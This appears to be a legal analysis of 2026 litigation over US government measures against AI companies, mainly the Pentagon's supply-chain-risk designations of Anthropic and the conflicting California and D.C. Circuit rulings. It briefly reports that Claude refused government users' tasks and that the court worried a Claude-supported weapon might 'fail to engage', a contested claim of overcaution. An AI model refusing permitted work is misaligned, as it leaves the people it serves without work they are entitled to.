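In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) the Supreme Court held, again by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" imports, but Chief Justice Roberts answered that the statute lists many things a President may do to foreign property and never mentions tariffs or duties. Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The Court did not decide whether trade deficits, one of the declared emergencies, were a real emergency.

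The ruling leaves intact the President's power to block dealings with a foreign AI developer, but it would be a serious obstacle if he used IEEPA to charge AI companies a fee or set safety standards for American models. It also suggests that a company would do better to challenge what an order does than to dispute the emergency behind it, because judges are reluctant to say that an emergency doesn't exist.

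*TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025) concerned the law that Congress passed in 2024 to make TikTok's owner sell the app, so presidential power was not in dispute. All nine justices upheld the law. They assumed that the First Amendment applied, but found that Congress had a reason unrelated to what anyone said on the app, which was to prevent China's government from obtaining data on about 170 million American users. They therefore asked only whether the law served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

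An order against a Chinese chatbot that stores Americans' conversations in China could rely on the same reasoning. If the government objected to the model's answers, the developer would argue that the order depends on content, which normally brings much stricter review. The government would do better to object to what the model does, such as breaking into networks. If an official wrote the order over a weekend, the government would also have a thinner record than Congress had after years of hearings and classified briefings.

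### How the Pentagon designated Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company and to name it a supply-chain risk. He carried out the second threat.

In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company. The formal decisions followed on 3 March under two procurement statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 lets the head of any agency exclude a supplier from that agency's information technology. It is part of the 2018 supply-chain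 law that the government later used against DeepSeek.

Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither lets officials stop a company from selling to private customers, so neither could force it to withdraw a model.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The rest of the dispute went to Judge Rita Lin at a federal trial court in California. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the posts and the section 3252 designation until she could decide the case.

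The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation on 8 April. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during a war. A developer that sought a similar suspension in an AI crisis would probably face the same comparison, and would have a weaker case if the government could show that lives were at risk.

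### The August judgment

On 27 August Lin decided most of the California case in Anthropic's favour without a trial, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

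Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not contradict this evidence and changed its argument, saying that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could do the same.

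Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's memo said the risk had grown because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly refused its terms. Lin didn't believe this, because in the two years that the limits on Claude had been in place, the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern.

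Under the Fifth Amendment's due process clause, the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before labelling it an adversary and taking away its right to compete for federal work. Officials can act without doing so when delay would defeat the purpose of the action, for instance when a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but Lin found no such urgency here.

**Administrative law.** She found several breaches of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned:

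- Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, as the government itself conceded.
- Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. A supplier that argues openly about contract terms is not one.
- The Pentagon never explained why less intrusive measures would not work. Its own rules also required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, not from Michael.
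- The stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael wrote his memo on the first business day after Hegseth's post, and the day after the designation he told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

Anthropic lost its *Youngstown* claim that the President had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had cited procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the President clearly lacked constitutional authority. The ruling offers little guidance on a shutdown order, because a President is in a far stronger legal position when he tells his own agencies what to buy than when he tells a private company to stop selling.

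Lin declared the measures unlawful, cancelled the designation and made the injunction permanent. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in California after the permanent injunction, and it is unclear whether the government later appealed the final judgment.

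### The September ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused government users more than once. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation abroad.

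Anthropic had answers to both points. The refusals in the California record occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and the company had worked with the agency to fix them. An Anthropic executive had asked questions about the operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority still thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a weapon system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

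Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Until a court or the Pentagon changes the designation, military contractors must keep Anthropic's products out of the work it covers.

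### Why the two courts disagreed

| | California, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the court reviewed | The two posts and the designation | The designation alone |
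| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Too late, with no urgency to excuse it | Prompt, with a fair chance to object |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation upheld |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority read "manipulate" to cover what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive, so training Claude to refuse a task counted. On that reading, almost any deliberate limit in a product could be a supply-chain risk. Henderson's view seems closer to what Congress intended, because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". But the majority's reading is possible, and the Secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary.

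The courts also saw the technology differently. Lin gave great weight to Anthropic's inability to access or change a model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

The wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about motive, since Hegseth signed both designations on the same day in the same dispute. Lin was also judging Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which no statute supported and which looks much more punitive than a purchasing decision. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it means no harm. That is a good reason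 for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't justify telling a contractor's accounting department to stop using it.

### Legion's lawsuit over the export order

Anthropic did not challenge the June export order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued in Washington less than two weeks after the models went offline. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a small company can't recover ground it loses while its competitors keep working. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Legion wanted the judge to cancel the order and planned to ask for a temporary block in the meantime.

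No ruling on the June order seems to have followed, so the main legal questions about it remain undecided. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and a court normally won't decide a dispute about an order that no longer exists. Legion could invoke the recognised exception for cases where the government might do the same again, and Michael's October remarks about keeping AI companies in line would help its argument.

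### Arguments for the next case

Challengers have done best by arguing that the statute doesn't authorize the order. That argument defeated the tariffs, the section 3252 designation and the first order to keep the Campbell coal plant open. It would be strong against a DPA order to withdraw a model, but weak against a properly declared IEEPA order that blocks a foreign service.

Speech claims depend heavily on what officials say. Lin relied on Amodei's public statements and did not decide whether a model's answers, or the way a company trains it, are speech. Her reasoning would give a developer little help if the Commerce Secretary sent it only a dry letter with technical evidence about attacks on water systems, but a good deal of help if he also called the company arrogant on social media.

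Due process claims are likely to be harder to win when the danger is more urgent, because an official who has evidence of an attack in progress can usually act first and hear from the company afterwards. Even a company that wins such a claim may remain under the order. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before it listed the firm as a Chinese military company. The court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the listing in place.

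The duty to give reasons doesn't cover every emergency measure. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the President, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the APA's rules on judicial review. Lutnick gave no explanation in his letter, yet it would have been harder to challenge for lack of reasons than Michael's memo. A challenger would have had to argue that Lutnick had clearly exceeded his authority or violated the Constitution.

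A company might also claim compensation for a taking of its property, an issue neither Anthropic ruling addressed. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses it caused while running a coal mine it had seized during a strike. But in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines the government had closed during the Second World War, because the government had never taken possession of them. Under that distinction, a developer could probably claim payment if officials took over its servers, but not if they only made it switch off a model for a few weeks.

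### Lawsuits and the length of a crisis

| Measure | First ruling on whether to block it | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | After 21 days: blocked, but an appeals court suspended the block | After 55 days: unlawful |
| Emergency tariffs, 2025 | After almost four months: blocked, but an appeals court suspended the block | After about a year: unlawful |
| Trump's and Hegseth's posts about Anthropic | After 27 days: blocked | After six months: unlawful |
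| Section 4713 designation of Anthropic | After 36 days: not blocked | After almost seven months: lawful |
| June export order | None | None; withdrawn after 18 days |

The export order lasted less time than passed between Hegseth's post and Lin's ruling blocking it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about five days. Judges can move faster than Lin did. In March 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked deportations under the Alien Enemies Act the day the migrants' lawyers sued. But a judge has to be fairly sure of the facts to do that, and in the first days of an AI incident the government may be the only party with the evidence.

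Anthropic's choices in 2026 show when a company is likely to sue. The March designation had no end date, and the company estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. To satisfy the Pentagon, it would have had to give up limits it considered essential to its purpose. In June, by contrast, the government wanted a safety problem fixed, and Anthropic could train a new filter in less time than a lawsuit was likely to take.

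Anthropic would also have had to keep the models offline while it argued its case. Even if it had won, it probably couldn't have recovered its lost sales, because the government is generally immune from such claims unless Congress has agreed to pay. It also needed the same officials to approve its foreign staff, buy its products and review its next model. While Legion was suing, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.
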